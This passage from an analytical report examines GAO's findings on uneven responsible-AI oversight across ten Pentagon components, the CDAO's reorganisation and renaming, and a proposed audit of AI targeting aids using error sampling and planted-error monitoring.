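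Components could have learned from each other through the Responsible AI Working Council, the programme's permanent forum since 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a responsible-use toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, officials from four components ran into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and had difficulty finding out what other components did. The council has since met again, but it still has no charter, and GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again".

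### What ten components answered

GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies. One of the agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency, reportedly supplied the outdated data for the Minab strike. Each organisation answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself.

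EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the fullest public count of the answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
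| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The four projects without matching requirements could be a serious problem, because engineers build to the requirements and testers check against them. If the launcher software has to find 95% of launchers but its requirements don't cover what the analyst must understand, the supplier can deliver a confusing display and still pass. The answer doesn't prove that this happened, though. A project may have strict accuracy requirements that nobody wrote with the tenets in mind, and Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage.

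Being at an early stage also partly excuses the three respondents who did not know about monitoring. But the launcher software needs a way to record which marks analysts reject and which later prove wrong, and building that in early is cheaper than adding it once units depend on the software.

The six components that had identified risks may be better prepared than the four that had not. Every targeting aid fails in some conditions, and a team that knows some of them can warn its users. If a team has found no risks, its project may be harmless, or the team may not have looked. Nine components had at least begun to set up an oversight body, but only seven had taken steps to define oversight activities, so at least two were setting one up without having begun to define what oversight would involve.

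The components answered questions about their own projects and had some reason to present them favourably. "Don't know" is fairly credible because it is embarrassing to admit, while "Yes, we will monitor it" is weaker evidence because it is easy to promise. The components answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, before the January 2026 AI strategy and the Minab strike. GAO updated its summaries of the projects with information up to March 2026, but it is unclear whether components would give the same answers now.

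GAO also warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, finding that four of the ten lacked such requirements would be consistent with anywhere from 12% to 74% of all projects lacking them. The total number of projects is also uncertain, because officials said it was probably higher than 378. As GAO noted in 2025, the department is exempt from a rule that requires other agencies to submit inventories of their AI, so outsiders can't easily check what the ten cases leave out.

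The answers don't measure how often any of the ten systems is wrong or how often its users notice. Analysts in a component that matched every requirement to the tenets could still approve most of their software's mistakes, and could be less careful than analysts in a component with poor paperwork.

### The recommendations

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. By 22 October, after only eight days, it had carried out neither, and it has not announced a deadline.

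The department has a mixed record of following such advice. In 2022 GAO recommended regular reviews of the department's AI strategy, and by March 2024 the CDAO had set up a yearly process. The department has been slower to act on a later recommendation to define and identify its AI workforce. It planned to label AI jobs in its personnel system by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and GAO had received no further information as of September 2025. Without those labels, the department can't easily tell whether it has enough people who can test a targeting aid.

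The department's own inspector general had examined the same office less than two years earlier. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…*, which covered how the office governs and buys AI, made two recommendations. The CDAO had dealt with one before the evaluation came out and had agreed on a response to the other.

GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. This is the strongest step GAO can take, because Congress controls the department's budget and can write the recommendations into law.

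The department could follow both new recommendations and still not know whether its systems work, because neither requires anyone to measure errors in the field. A charter makes meetings more likely, and seven more specialists could help many projects. GAO could also have asked the department to report how many planted mistakes users caught in a sample of deployed systems.

### Who oversees the programme

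The office that must act on the recommendations has repeatedly moved within the Pentagon's hierarchy. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces it to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department founded in 2018 under its chief information officer. In December 2021 the deputy secretary ordered the creation of the CDAO as the centre's successor. This moved the office up the hierarchy, since its head reported directly to the deputy secretary.

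On 14 August 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, a new deputy secretary moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later negotiated with Anthropic. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Michael had 60 days to produce a new AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the office's founding charter.

The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the centre's first director, said it signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". The CDAO's deputy, Andrew Mapes, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said that the move had made AI more prominent and spared the office from running its own business operations. The department has adopted AI quickly since then, so Mapes seems to be right about the priority of AI in general.

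The move makes the Responsible AI Division a less independent check. If the division now finds that a popular system is unreliable, its warning goes up to an under secretary whose job is to get AI into use quickly. CDAO (2025) said the move would "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation". The conflict is older than the move, however, because the CDAO has always had to promote AI as well as oversee it. The move also can't explain why the council stopped meeting, since the meetings stopped in late 2024 and resumed in the same month as the move. The restructuring is a better explanation for the empty posts, or at least for the decision to leave them empty.

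On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order requiring federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who leads it, said in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". Existing programmes continue unchanged.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines that far exceed human abilities. The name poorly describes this software, which confuses crane trucks with rocket launchers. Nobody appears to have tested whether the name makes users trust the software more. But the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, so an impressive name could plausibly do some harm.

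The renaming also made it harder to find out who is responsible. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's new website lists only Stanley and Mapes, whereas earlier versions named other officials. An unnamed source said that the director of the Maven Smart System had left that post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. The Pentagon would not say who was running Maven, nine months after the system was used in planning the strike on the school. Even if there is an acting director whom every Maven user knows, Congress and the public can't question an official whom the department won't name.

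### Lessons that stay with one buyer

GAO found a related weakness in how the department buys AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Defense Department, and 44 contracts and agreements behind them. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. Officials said their policies did not require it, and all four agreed to change this.

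The lessons could include contract terms on data rights and testing, which determine what a buyer can check later. In the October audit, an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the Army persuaded a supplier to hand over error rates for each type of terrain but did not record how, an Air Force team buying similar software a year later might not think to ask for them before signing the contract, and might have no right to them afterwards. The Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much targeting work takes place. With a shared record, other units could at least plan for that before they bought anything.

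### Four questions for a targeting aid

GAO has a more thorough method than the survey. In 2021 it published an accountability framework for AI, which it developed with experts from government, industry and nonprofit organisations (Martin, 2021, *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability*). The framework has four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. It covers a system from design through to continuous monitoring in use.

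GAO has applied the framework to a single Department of Homeland Security system, which detects personal information in cybersecurity work. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reproduces GAO's finding that the department fully followed four of 11 practices and partly followed five. The department had not documented where the system's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. These findings are much more specific than a finding that a project has taken "at least one step" towards a tenet, and they show the system's managers what to fix.

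For the launcher software, an auditor could turn the four parts into these questions:

| Part | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who can suspend the software today, and has anyone ever done so? | A written order naming the person, records of past suspensions, and an unannounced drill |
| Data | Do the training and test pictures resemble what the drone sees here? | Records of where and when each set of pictures came from, compared with recent local video |
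| Performance | How many approved marks are wrong, and how many launchers do the software and analysts miss? | Samples of approved marks, rejected marks and unmarked video, which specialists check against other sources |
| Monitoring | If the software got worse next week, who would notice, and how soon? | Weekly results for each software version, planted errors, and records of what staff did after a warning |

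The auditor should ask both the analysts and their commander the governance question. If the order names a safety officer but the night shift doesn't know how to reach that person, the check doesn't work at night.

For a system like Maven, the question about data also has to cover the records behind each target. The auditor could test those records by comparing 100 buildings in the target database with recent satellite images.

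The performance question takes the most work to answer. Suppose specialists check 200 approved marks against photographs and reports that the original analysts did not have, and find 20 errors. The share of wrong approvals is then probably between 6% and 15%. That estimate is precise enough for a commander who expected 1% to see that something is badly wrong. At half an hour per mark, the check takes 100 hours. The specialists must also review video that the software left unmarked, because they can't find missed launchers by checking only approved marks.

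Monitoring data are easy to misread. If analysts usually reject 40 of 400 marks a week and the figure jumps to 60, the change is unlikely to be chance, and the software may have got worse. But if the figure falls to 20, either the software has improved or the analysts have stopped checking. If they still catch most of the errors deliberately planted among the marks, the software has probably improved. Seven of the ten components in GAO's survey expected continuous monitoring of their systems' outputs, and an auditor could start by asking each of them whether it plans to count both the marks analysts reject and the planted errors they catch.
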